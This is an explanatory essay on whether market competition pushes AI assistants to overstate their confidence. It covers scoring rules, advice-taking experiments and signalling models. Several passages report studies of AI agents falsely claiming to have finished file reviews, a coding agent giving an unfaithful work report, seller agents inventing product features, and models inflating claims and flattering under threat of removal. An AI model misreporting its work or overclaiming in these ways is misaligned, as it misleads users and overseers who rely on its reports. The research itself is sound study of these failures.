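# Does Competition Among AI Assistants Reward Overclaiming?

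## Calibration, overclaiming and the ways competition can act on them

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks on request, and most run on large language models. Their developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for users, places on public rankings and contracts with firms. People choosing an assistant can tell immediately how confident an answer sounds, but they may learn only later, or never, whether it was right. Competition may therefore favour assistants that claim more than they can support over those that report their uncertainty accurately. The evidence on this hypothesis is mixed.

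Suppose two assistants each answer 70% of their users' questions correctly. Assistant A states 70% confidence in every answer, assistant B states 95%, and they are otherwise identical. A user who tallied the results over a few hundred questions would stop believing B's number. But someone who compares their answers to a single question has only the stated confidence to go on, and would probably choose B because its number is higher.

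Real systems come close to this. *MarketBench* (2026) compared six models' estimates of their chances of solving 93 programming tasks with their actual results. Each model solved between 75.3% and 80.6% of the tasks, but their average stated chance of success ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was sharply overconfident, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini were underconfident. A buyer choosing by stated confidence would have seen a gap of over 30 points between models whose success rates differed by about five.

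### The price of exaggeration

A speaker is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 70% of the claims they make at 70% confidence turn out true. A is calibrated and B is not. Statisticians measure the difference with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

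| Stated confidence | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Expected loss at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% (assistant A) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% (assistant B) | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

If the true chance of being right is *p* and the speaker states *q*, the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term, here 0.21, is the same whatever the speaker states. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is 0.0625 for B and zero only when *q* equals *p*. B would score better even by stating 50%, which favors neither outcome. But understating confidence also adds to the loss, by 0.04 when a speaker who is right 70% of the time states 50%.

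Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster who believes *Q* can expect at least as high a reward for reporting *Q* as for reporting any other forecast *P*. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected reward. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Its inventor had competition of a sort in mind. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters were studying the scoring system instead of the weather, and he wanted a score that gave them no reason to. A forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them, he wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself". (Brier summed the squared gaps over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and A would get 0.42 on it.)

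That verdict holds for a forecaster whose employer tracks scores over many questions. Both assistants are right on seven questions in ten, and on those B's loss is smaller than A's. Exaggeration increases B's loss only on the other three. Someone who judges one answer at a time will therefore usually find B the better forecaster, even when using the Brier score.

### Being right and knowing how often

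Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a town where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. It is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and a refinement score, which measures how well the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones.

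Assistants A and B have the same refinement score, 0.21, because neither indicates which of its answers are wrong. A's honesty is therefore limited to telling users how often to expect an error.

In tests of real models, the two properties do not always go together. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% each time (lower is better). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most right answers, 82.7%, and tied for the best Brier score at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right but still scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% for every answer would have scored about 0.208, so the volunteer must have known fairly well which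 answers to doubt.

Miscalibration like B's is also easy to correct with a record of past forecasts. A user who knows that B's "95%" comes true 70% of the time can read it as "70%" and not be misled. Foster and Hart prove that if a user replaces each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number, the score improves in the long run by the amount of the miscalibration. Steady exaggeration therefore misleads only people without the record, but most people choosing an assistant don't have it.

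### What assistants overclaim about

Overclaiming means stating more confidence, ability or success than the speaker's evidence supports. Assistant B overclaims about single answers, the form that most research has measured. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and found 88% average confidence against 79% accuracy. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within one year, the models were overconfident, stating 34.2% confidence where the true chance was 9.6%. With an easier margin of twenty years, they were underconfident, stating 80.5% where the true chance was 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, but in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), the human participants overrated their accuracy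 by only about 4 points, while five older models overrated theirs by 20 to 60.

Claims about ability are predictions about work that has not started. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, keeping only those it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. After the researchers removed faulty and already solved entries, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it solved nine problems, or 10.3%. Producing nine new theorems and counterexamples is remarkable, but the model's Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by stating 50% every time. The design probably widened the gap between stated and actual success, because choosing problems the model thinks it can solve favors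 those it overrates. The estimates were still informative, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and only 5 of the other 70. Experience does not always correct such estimates. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which an older version of Google's Gemini identified, on average, fewer than one of 20 sketches and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4.

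Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, can also report work as finished when it is not. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and checked the logs to see which files they had opened. Reading a single line counted as opening a file, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a full review and another 27.5% did not mention the unopened files. Runs with a false claim of completeness missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates describe demanding reviews rather than agent work in general.

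A coding agent's false report that a task is done may not look made up. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests but pushed its work to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the pull request the user cared about. Some false reports may simply be misjudgements. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a test in which separate agents assessed finished code, using the same model as the agent that wrote it. They predicted a 73% success rate, but the true rate was 35%.

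Sellers can overclaim by inventing product features. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents sell software tools and can rewrite the product descriptions between rounds. In the experiment's Amazon markets, the original descriptions listed an average of 0.4 data fields that the tool did not deliver. By the last five rounds, the average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the seller models and to 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

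Overclaiming differs from honest error. Assistant A is wrong three times in ten but never overclaims, while B overclaims even when it is right, because its evidence supported only 70% confidence. Smyth and colleagues separate hallucinations from overclaims by what a statement is checked against. A hallucination (a fluent falsehood) conflicts with the input or with facts about the world, while the overclaims they count conflict with the agent's own log of what it did. Neither test requires establishing intent. Flattery, which the field calls sycophancy, is also distinct from overclaiming, because an assistant can echo the user's opinion or praise the user in very tentative language.

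### Three meanings of overconfidence

Psychologists faced a similar ambiguity. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that researchers used "overconfidence" to mean three things. Overestimation is when, for example, a student thinks she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is when she believes she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty. For example, people asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile give ranges that are far too narrow.

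Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision need not occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score yet believe that others did better. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their score yet believe that they did better than others. Asking "how sure are you of this answer?" cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, as Michael and colleagues concede about their own test of AI models. Overplacement is neglected, but it matters in a market because users choosing between assistants want to know which is better. If one assistant says it is 95% sure of an answer, a user may conclude that it is better than its rival, even though it may not have claimed to be.

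Moore and Healy explain that people have imperfect information about how they did, so their estimates fall somewhere between what they expected beforehand and the truth. When a task turns out harder than expected, this alone leads them to overestimate their performance, even without vanity or a rival. Michael and colleagues offer a similar account of their models. An assistant's overconfidence therefore doesn't prove that competition caused it. The evidence has to show that assistants make bigger claims, or that those that exaggerate become more successful, when there is competition.

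### Three routes from competition to overclaiming

The simplest way competition can increase overclaiming is for users to switch from A to B. Neither system changes, but the average answer people receive becomes more exaggerated because more of the answers come from B.

Developers can also train models toward whatever succeeds in competition. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) notes that there are clear incentives to optimise models for competitive markets. If the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, training may make the model sound more confident. This changes the model itself, so its new habits carry over to settings where there is no competition.

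Or a system may adjust its claims to the situation, in which case a developer who tests it outside any contest would miss the overclaiming that competition prompts. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, had four leading models debate with and without a notice that there would be one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. On persuasive essays, the notice raised a combined score for puffery (inflated claims about one's own work), aggression, inflammatory tone and flattery from 0.27 to 1.18. On questions with a definite right answer, the score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. When a judge commented on the merits, the essay score fell to 0.71. The threat of removal is cruder than ordinary commercial pressure, but *Toolflation* found that a milder cue also had an effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers exaggerated more when told that revenue depended entirely on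 selection, and only mildly when asked to claim only what the tool returned.

### How a small edge compounds

Suppose that users drift towards B because its confident manner gives it an advantage of 0.10 logits per round. A logit is the unit of log-odds, and an advantage of 0.10 logits turns an even choice into about 52.5 to 47.5, a difference few people would notice. Each round multiplies the odds in B's favour by *e*^0.1, or about 1.105. If the shares start equal, B's share after *n* rounds is 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.1*n*)).

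| Rounds | Odds, B to A | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 30 | 20.1 | 95% |

The 0.10 is an assumption. Whether real voters reward or punish hedging (wording that signals uncertainty, warranted or not) has to be measured. If the 0.10 had a negative sign, the same formula would put A at 88%.

The compounding also depends on assumptions. One is that an assistant's current popularity affects users' next choice, for instance because newcomers hear about assistants from existing users. If users instead compared the two answers afresh each time, B would take 52.5% and stay there. Another is that every user chooses again in every round. If only one in ten did so and the rest kept their current assistant out of habit, B would need about 200 rounds to reach the same 88%.

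In the table, nobody learns from outcomes either. Suppose instead that each round brings one question, and that users who discover an error penalize B more than A because B sounded surer. The extra penalty needed to cancel B's edge depends heavily on how often users discover errors, which occur in 30% of rounds. If users discover all of them, 0.33 logits per discovered error is enough. If they discover one in ten, the penalty has to be about 3.3 logits, which would turn an even choice into roughly 28 to 1 against B.

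Finally, the example assumes that the developers don't respond to each other. If A's developer also raises A's stated confidence to 95%, B loses its edge and market shares stop changing. Someone watching only market shares would see nothing wrong, although every user now gets inflated confidence figures. A's developer could instead publish both assistants' accuracy records, and B's developer would then have to explain B's 95%.

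## How people choose between a confident adviser and a calibrated one

Psychologists have studied whether customers choose the adviser who sounds more confident, and whether a visible track record changes their minds. Most of these experiments used human advisers. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) is the closest match to the contest between assistants A and B.

Volunteers guessed people's weights from photographs and received cash for correct guesses. In each of eight rounds, they first bought advice from one of four other volunteers, who had each divided 100 percentage points among ranges of possible weights. In an example from Ariely's *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (2009), one adviser puts 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighbouring range, while a more confident one puts all 100% on 170–179. Buyers saw each adviser's percentages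 before choosing, but not the weights they applied to. Users of AI assistants usually see the answer as well, so the experiment isolates the effect of stated confidence better than most real markets would.

The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, according to Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, which reposts a 2009 *New Scientist* report on the work. Advisers made their forecasts narrower as the game went on, though Ariely notes that the forecasts did not become more accurate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence more than outweighed this.

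A seller without rivals also has a reason to sound sure, so Radzevick and Moore compared the market with fixed pairs, in which each customer could only buy or refuse one adviser's forecast. The paired advisers were overconfident too, and this helped them sell, but their overconfidence did not escalate and was lower than in the market.

Competition also increased overconfidence when some advisers were better than others. This is a harder test, because buyers have more to gain from looking at past results when quality varies. If all advisers are equally good, a buyer loses no accuracy by picking the boldest.

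### Why trusting confidence usually works

Buyers in the weight-guessing market chose before they saw any advice. Paul Price and Eric Stone gave people much more information and still found a preference for the bolder adviser. They showed college students two fictional advisers' estimates of the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. Both advisers got the same number of stocks right, but one gave more extreme probabilities. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. This two-to-one preference equals about 0.69 logits, seven times the edge assumed for assistant B. It comes from a single hypothetical hiring decision, so it is weak evidence of how far real users would drift over many rounds.

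Stone's explanation is that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy, and judge the more confident adviser to have been right more often even when that is false. If so, the students misread the record rather than ignoring it.

Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic, and it is a useful rule of thumb. People give narrower ranges on subjects they know well, which is why Moore, quoted in the *New Scientist* report, thinks following the most confident person often makes sense. Suppose half of all advisers are experts who are right 90% of the time, half are novices who are right 60% of the time, and everyone states their true accuracy. A customer who picks an adviser at random gets correct advice 75% of the time, while one who picks only from those who state 90% gets it 90% of the time.

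If a quarter of the novices start claiming 90%, advice from people who claim 90% is correct 84% of the time. That falls to 80% if half the novices exaggerate, and to 75%, no better than picking at random, if all of them do. So a customer who can't check anything is still better off choosing a confident adviser even after many novices have begun to exaggerate, and the novices who still say "60%" get no customers.

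The heuristic doesn't help people choose between A and B, because they are equally accurate. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, a 2026 study, sets out a rational benchmark under which differences in advisers' average confidence should not affect their influence when their accuracy is similar. The person taking the advice should first put everyone's confidence on a common scale, which requires a record of past forecasts.

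### What visible errors change

Confidence can hurt an adviser's credibility once people catch an error. Tenney and colleagues gave participants hypothetical eyewitness testimony, then revealed that a witness had been wrong. The error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did much less harm to one who had been less sure. Tenney and colleagues proposed that people presume a speaker is calibrated until they see evidence otherwise.

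This seems to contradict Price and Stone, whose students saw the results and preferred the overconfident adviser anyway. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the difference lay in the effort required. A witness caught in one plain error is easy to judge, whereas comparing two advisers' probabilities over 24 stocks takes some work. ("Cheap talk" is the economists' term for messages that cost nothing to send and that the recipient cannot check on arrival.)

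A weight-guessing experiment with 184 people used fictional advisers so that confidence and accuracy could be set separately. Each adviser stated either about 95% or about 30% confidence, and was either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. Participants made an estimate, saw the advice, could revise their estimate, and then learned the true weight.

Participants later rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. The accurate adviser scored 4.00 when confident and 3.67 when modest. The inaccurate adviser scored 2.84 when modest but only 2.23 when confident. Sah and colleagues then measured how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the advice. On five further photographs, without feedback or stated confidence, participants moved 84% of the way toward an adviser who had been accurate and 54% of the way toward one who had been wrong every time. The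 adviser's earlier confidence made no significant difference to how far they moved.

The researchers then varied how easily people could find out whether the advice was right. Of 377 new participants, some received this feedback free after each photograph, some received none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Movement toward a confident adviser | Movement toward a modest adviser |
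|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| On sale for one ticket | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

With free feedback, accuracy determined whom people followed, and the gap between the confident and the modest adviser was not statistically significant. Without feedback, accuracy had no effect and confidence had a large one. People were more cautious when rating advisers than when acting on their advice. They rated a confident, accurate adviser's credibility at 3.54 without feedback and 4.41 when they could see that the advice was right, but they moved about equally far toward the advice in both cases (89% and 84%).

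When feedback was for sale, 44% of participants bought it at least once, and they took up about 22% of the offers. Among those who never bought any, movement was 83% toward confident advisers and 42% toward modest ones. Among buyers, the figures were 67% and 68%. This comparison may overstate the benefit of feedback, because buyers could have been more careful to begin with.

Confidence also discouraged checking. Over five photographs, people bought feedback an average of 1.58 times when their adviser was modest and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. If users check AI assistants in the same proportions, they will discover A's errors about two and a half times as often as B's, even though both make the same number. B's penalty for each discovered error would then have to be two and a half times A's just to make their total penalties equal.

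It is less clear how cheap feedback has to be. One ticket was a high price, since a perfect estimate earned only two. The information also arrived after participants had given their final answer, so it could help only with later photographs. Many who refused may just have wanted to keep the ticket. Sah and colleagues tested no price between zero and half the maximum winnings. Their inaccurate advisers were also wrong every time, so a single check would reveal an error, whereas a single check on B would usually find it right.

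### Whether advisers learn from punishment

Radzevick and Moore put much of the blame on customers, who were "getting what they paid for". If so, advisers should tone down their claims once customers begin to punish overconfidence. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this with 216 people who predicted whether each of ten stocks would end above a set price. Some predicted in private. Others acted as advisers and earned a ticket for a prize draw each time a client, who saw only the adviser's confidence, bought the prediction.

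The client was a program that Van Zant based on the choices of real advice seekers and set up so that overconfidence would be a losing strategy overall. In the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of being hired by 5%. In later rounds, confidence made no difference after a correct prediction, but each extra point lowered the odds by 5% after a wrong one.

Participants averaged 81% confidence and were right 53% of the time. Advisers were about a third of a standard deviation more overconfident than people predicting in private, and the gap remained in the last round. People predicting in private became less overconfident after an error, while advisers did not. In Van Zant's further experiments, advisers inflated their confidence most when they knew others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests.

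Being ignored can make an adviser overstate the evidence more. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, a 2017 experiment, 120 advisers looked at a grid of black and white squares and told a client how sure they were about where a coin was hidden. They generally overstated the evidence, and did so more when the client was ignoring them than when the client had selected them.

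This is weak evidence about how AI companies will behave. Van Zant's advisers had ten rounds of noisy feedback, while a company with millions of users can measure fairly precisely what happens after a confident error. If companies also keep exaggerating despite a penalty, inexperience is unlikely to be the reason.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Assistant A could report its 70% confidence by saying "I'm not sure, but I think it's X" or "there is a 70% chance that it's X". The two sentences may carry the same information, but listeners treat them differently.

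In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events with the help of an adviser. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a numerical probability or a range of outcomes, or who called one event "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that most participants who had to choose directly between two advisers favoured the one whose advice included uncertainty. However, people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added the word "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that people followed a numerical estimate at least as readily when it came with a confidence interval.

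Gaertig and Simmons also cite research suggesting that advisers sometimes overclaim deliberately because they believe that admitting uncertainty will hurt them. If their own results are right, those advisers are often trying to avoid a penalty that does not exist, and A could keep its users by stating its 70% estimate firmly.

The results are hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's, because people in that study chose the bolder adviser by two to one even though the cautious one also gave numerical probabilities. But Price and Stone compared bolder numbers with more cautious ones, whereas Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain advice with certain advice about events that anyone would expect to be uncertain. An adviser who is certain about such an event can look foolish.

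*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* supports this reading. In its experiments on financial advice, product performance and sports, people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though the effect depended on how certain the situation seemed. Advisers could also look more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. An assistant that says 95% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones would benefit from this and be more useful than A, which says 70% every time.

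Gaertig and Simmons found that people tolerate uncertainty in forecasts, but that tolerance may not extend to questions that already have an answer, as many questions put to AI assistants do. A 70% forecast for a football match can reflect good knowledge of the match, while a 70% answer about which year a treaty was signed reflects gaps in the assistant's knowledge, and users may hear it as "I'm not sure".

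### When the adviser is an AI

People tend to give other people's advice too little weight relative to their own opinion. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, cites evidence that they do this less when the adviser is an algorithm, though they are still somewhat reluctant to take its advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, participants moved their portfolios only part of the way toward an AI's recommendation.

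Because of this reluctance, an overconfident AI can help. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments by Kailas Vodrahalli, James Zou and colleagues in which people answered either-or questions, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answers. The four tasks were dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, placing landmarks in the right city and answering questions about census data. For about half the participants, the researchers inflated the AI's stated confidence, for instance from 70% to 80%. Accuracy rose by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. People had often ignored advice given at 60% to 70% confidence, but changed their answers far more readily when the stated confidence was 80% to 90%.

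The gain depended on the AI being better at these tasks than the people it advised. A user who is right 60% of the time alone might follow an AI only when it states at least 75% confidence. If the AI is right 70% of the time and says so, the user ignores it and stays at 60%. If it states 80% instead, the user follows it and reaches 70%. But if the AI is right only half the time and states 80%, the user follows it and falls to 50%. Michael and colleagues found that language models overstate their confidence most on hard questions, where following them is likely to do the most harm.

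Nor would competition find the helpful amount of exaggeration. That amount depends on how good the AI is compared with its user and on how heavily the user discounts advice. Commercial rivalry rewards whatever gets an assistant chosen, which could be much more. Vodrahalli and colleagues assigned the AI's confidence level themselves, so their participants never chose between a calibrated assistant and an inflated one. (Votes in chatbot arenas are closer to that choice.)

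An AI can also help by being underconfident. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that the cells were cancerous. They practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy and were often close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its verdicts.

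Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration part of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' barely changed. At the start, almost half of all responses were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. In the group that saw the cautious probabilities, that share fell below 40%. All three groups became slightly better at classifying cells, with no clear difference between them, so people seem mainly to have learned from the cautious probabilities to give less extreme answers.

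The two experiments found benefits from opposite kinds of miscalibration because they measured different outcomes. Inflated confidence helped people decide while a better-informed AI was advising them, whereas understated confidence improved the judgements they later made alone. A user choosing an assistant to help with an immediate question has little reason to care about the second benefit, and might well find the cautious display annoying.

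Users can pick up overconfidence in the same way. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites Li and colleagues (2025), who found that people's confidence in their own judgements moved toward the AI's average confidence and stayed there. This worsened calibration for the majority, who were already overconfident. If chatbots have the same effect, people who use an assistant like B will become surer of the answers they reach with it, and may check fewer of them.

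## What a single adviser gains by exaggerating, and what reputation does about it

Many people in those experiments treated confidence as a sign of accuracy. Economic models of advice usually assume a more suspicious listener, who knows what the adviser stands to gain and allows for it. Such a listener is hard to fool, but an adviser with something to gain also finds it hard to tell them anything precise.

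*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and can offer only cheap talk about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The two prefer somewhat different actions, and the receiver knows how much their preferences differ.

In the simplest case, the sender's information is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to that number, while the sender wants one higher by a fixed bias, *b*. Each loses the square of the gap between the action and their own ideal. Suppose the number is an AI assistant's true chance of completing a task, the action is how far a user relies on it, and the bias is 0.1. An assistant with a 70% chance wants the user to rely on it as if it had an 80% chance.

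### Why a known exaggerator ends up vague

If the user believed every number, this assistant would say "80%". A user who knows about the bias would subtract ten points. But then the assistant would do better to say "90%", and the user would have to subtract twenty. Every correction gives the assistant a reason to inflate its number further, until the number reaches the top of the scale.

Vague messages avoid this problem. Suppose the assistant says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at 0.3. The user, who knows where the boundary is, acts on the middle of each range: 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An assistant whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers 0.15 if its number is lower and 0.65 if its number is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

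A boundary at 0.5 would fail. The user would act on 0.25 after hearing "low" and on 0.75 after hearing "high". If the true chance were 0.45 and the assistant's target were 0.55, saying "high" would bring the user closer to that target.

A third message is impossible when the bias is 0.1. The assistant must have no preference between neighboring messages at each boundary, which requires every range to be 4*b*, or 0.4, longer than the one below it. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fit on the scale. With three, the second and third would exceed the first by 0.4 and 0.8, which already add up to more than the scale's length of 1. By the same arithmetic, a bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more rules out any useful communication. At any bias, it is also possible that messages convey nothing, because if the user ignores them all, the assistant has no reason to choose its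 words carefully.

| What the messages convey (bias 0.1) | User's expected loss | Assistant's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact number | 0 | 0.010 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |

The user's average action is 0.5 in all three rows, so the assistant never gets any extra reliance. Its incentive to exaggerate only makes it harder to believe, and it would do best if something forced it to tell the truth. Rasmusen makes the same point about a similar game, in which the receiver ignores the message and both sides end up worse off than if honesty were enforced.

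The result changes if lying carries a direct penalty, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) adds to Sobel and Crawford's setting. Suppose the penalty is *k* times the square of the gap between the stated and the true number. If the user subtracts *b*/*k* from every claim, the assistant does best by exaggerating by *b*/*k*. With *k* = 1, the assistant adds ten points, the user subtracts ten, and the user is left with the true number. This fails near the top of the scale. An assistant whose true number is 95% cannot claim 105%, so the highest claims bunch together at 100%.

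### Eight models in the sender's place

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in Sobel and Crawford's game, making 39,569 calls. In each prompt, the researchers gave the model the number, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. Four of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, reason before they answer. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from the logged messages which number each kind of message stood for.

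The models reported the exact number when there was no bias and generally reported the number plus the bias when there was one, rather than becoming vague. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, the theory allows only two messages, which would convey about 18% of the available information, but the models' messages conveyed about 82%. (These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which often ignored the required format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

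Adding the bias gained the models nothing, because the program learned to subtract it. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models how many ranges the theory allows. The four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four never did. The researchers scored the text of the messages directly because their original program had misread many accurate ranges. Some of the correct answers may have come from complying with the prompt or recalling the theory. When the prompt asked for two more ranges than the theory permits, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly gave the correct ranges instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

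Vagueness rarely helped the sender. The hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's loss would be 0.050 with the theory's two messages and 0.014 with full disclosure. The program adapted to whatever a model sent, so it corrected for any exaggeration, and withholding detail only made its guesses worse.

This is weak evidence about how users without such a program would fare. Someone who took "number plus bias" at face value would do what the sender wanted, which would reduce the sender's loss to zero and leave the user with a loss of 0.014. The models' usual message is therefore harmless to a receiver with hundreds of past examples, but not to a trusting one. Hasani Balyani and colleagues caution that their results don't show what models would do where vagueness would benefit the sender.

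Many sellers have a stronger bias than any in this experiment. An assistant that earns a fee for every task, whatever its chance of success, gains more the more the user relies on it. It will always send whichever message increases reliance most, so the user learns nothing from a single message. Its claims can be informative only if it has something to lose later.

### Advisers who want to look well informed

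Caring about reputation may not be enough to make an adviser fully honest. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who cares only about appearing well informed. An evaluator hears the expert's report, later sees what happened, and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, except in specially balanced cases, the expert cannot credibly report everything it knows.

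Suppose a forecaster has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. Before the forecaster sees this evidence, both it and the evaluator think there is an 80% chance of rain. The evidence then points to a dry day. The forecaster should weigh 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for a dry day against 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for rain, which makes rain 63% likely. If it wants to be proved right, it will therefore say "rain". It would also have said "rain" if the evidence had pointed to rain, so the evaluator learns nothing from the forecast.

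In this example, the forecaster can report honestly only if the evaluator initially puts the chance of rain between 30% and 70%. Better evidence widens this range. If the forecaster's evidence is right 90% of the time, the range is 10% to 90%.

When evidence varies in strength, experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples shift their reports toward what the evaluator already expects, because an extreme prediction is more likely to seem poorly informed. An AI assistant with the same motive would tend to agree with a user who already held a strong view. Its agreement would look like flattery, even though the assistant was only trying to look accurate. It would also falsely reassure the user, because the assistant would have agreed whatever its evidence showed.

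Experts have less reason to stay close to the expected answer when they know how good they are. More able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs, so a bold report can suggest ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that whether experts exaggerate depends on what the evaluator thinks they are reporting. Experts want to exaggerate if the evaluator expects their overall conclusion, but they remain conservative if the evaluator expects the raw evidence, though the most able are less so. An assistant's stated confidence is closer to a conclusion than to raw evidence, so an assistant that knew its own ability would probably have a reason to exaggerate.

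An expert can also protect its reputation by recommending something nobody can judge. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025) model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option leaves the expert's reputation unchanged. If the client tries the risky one, everyone sees whether it works.

The expert recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is high enough. The threshold is the reputational loss from a failure divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a success. An expert who gains 1 from a success and loses 2 from a failure needs a 67% chance of success. An expert with a better reputation might gain only 0.5 from a success and lose 3 from a failure, which raises the threshold to 86%. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that a better reputation makes experts more cautious if it raises the loss from a failure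 enough relative to the gain from a success.

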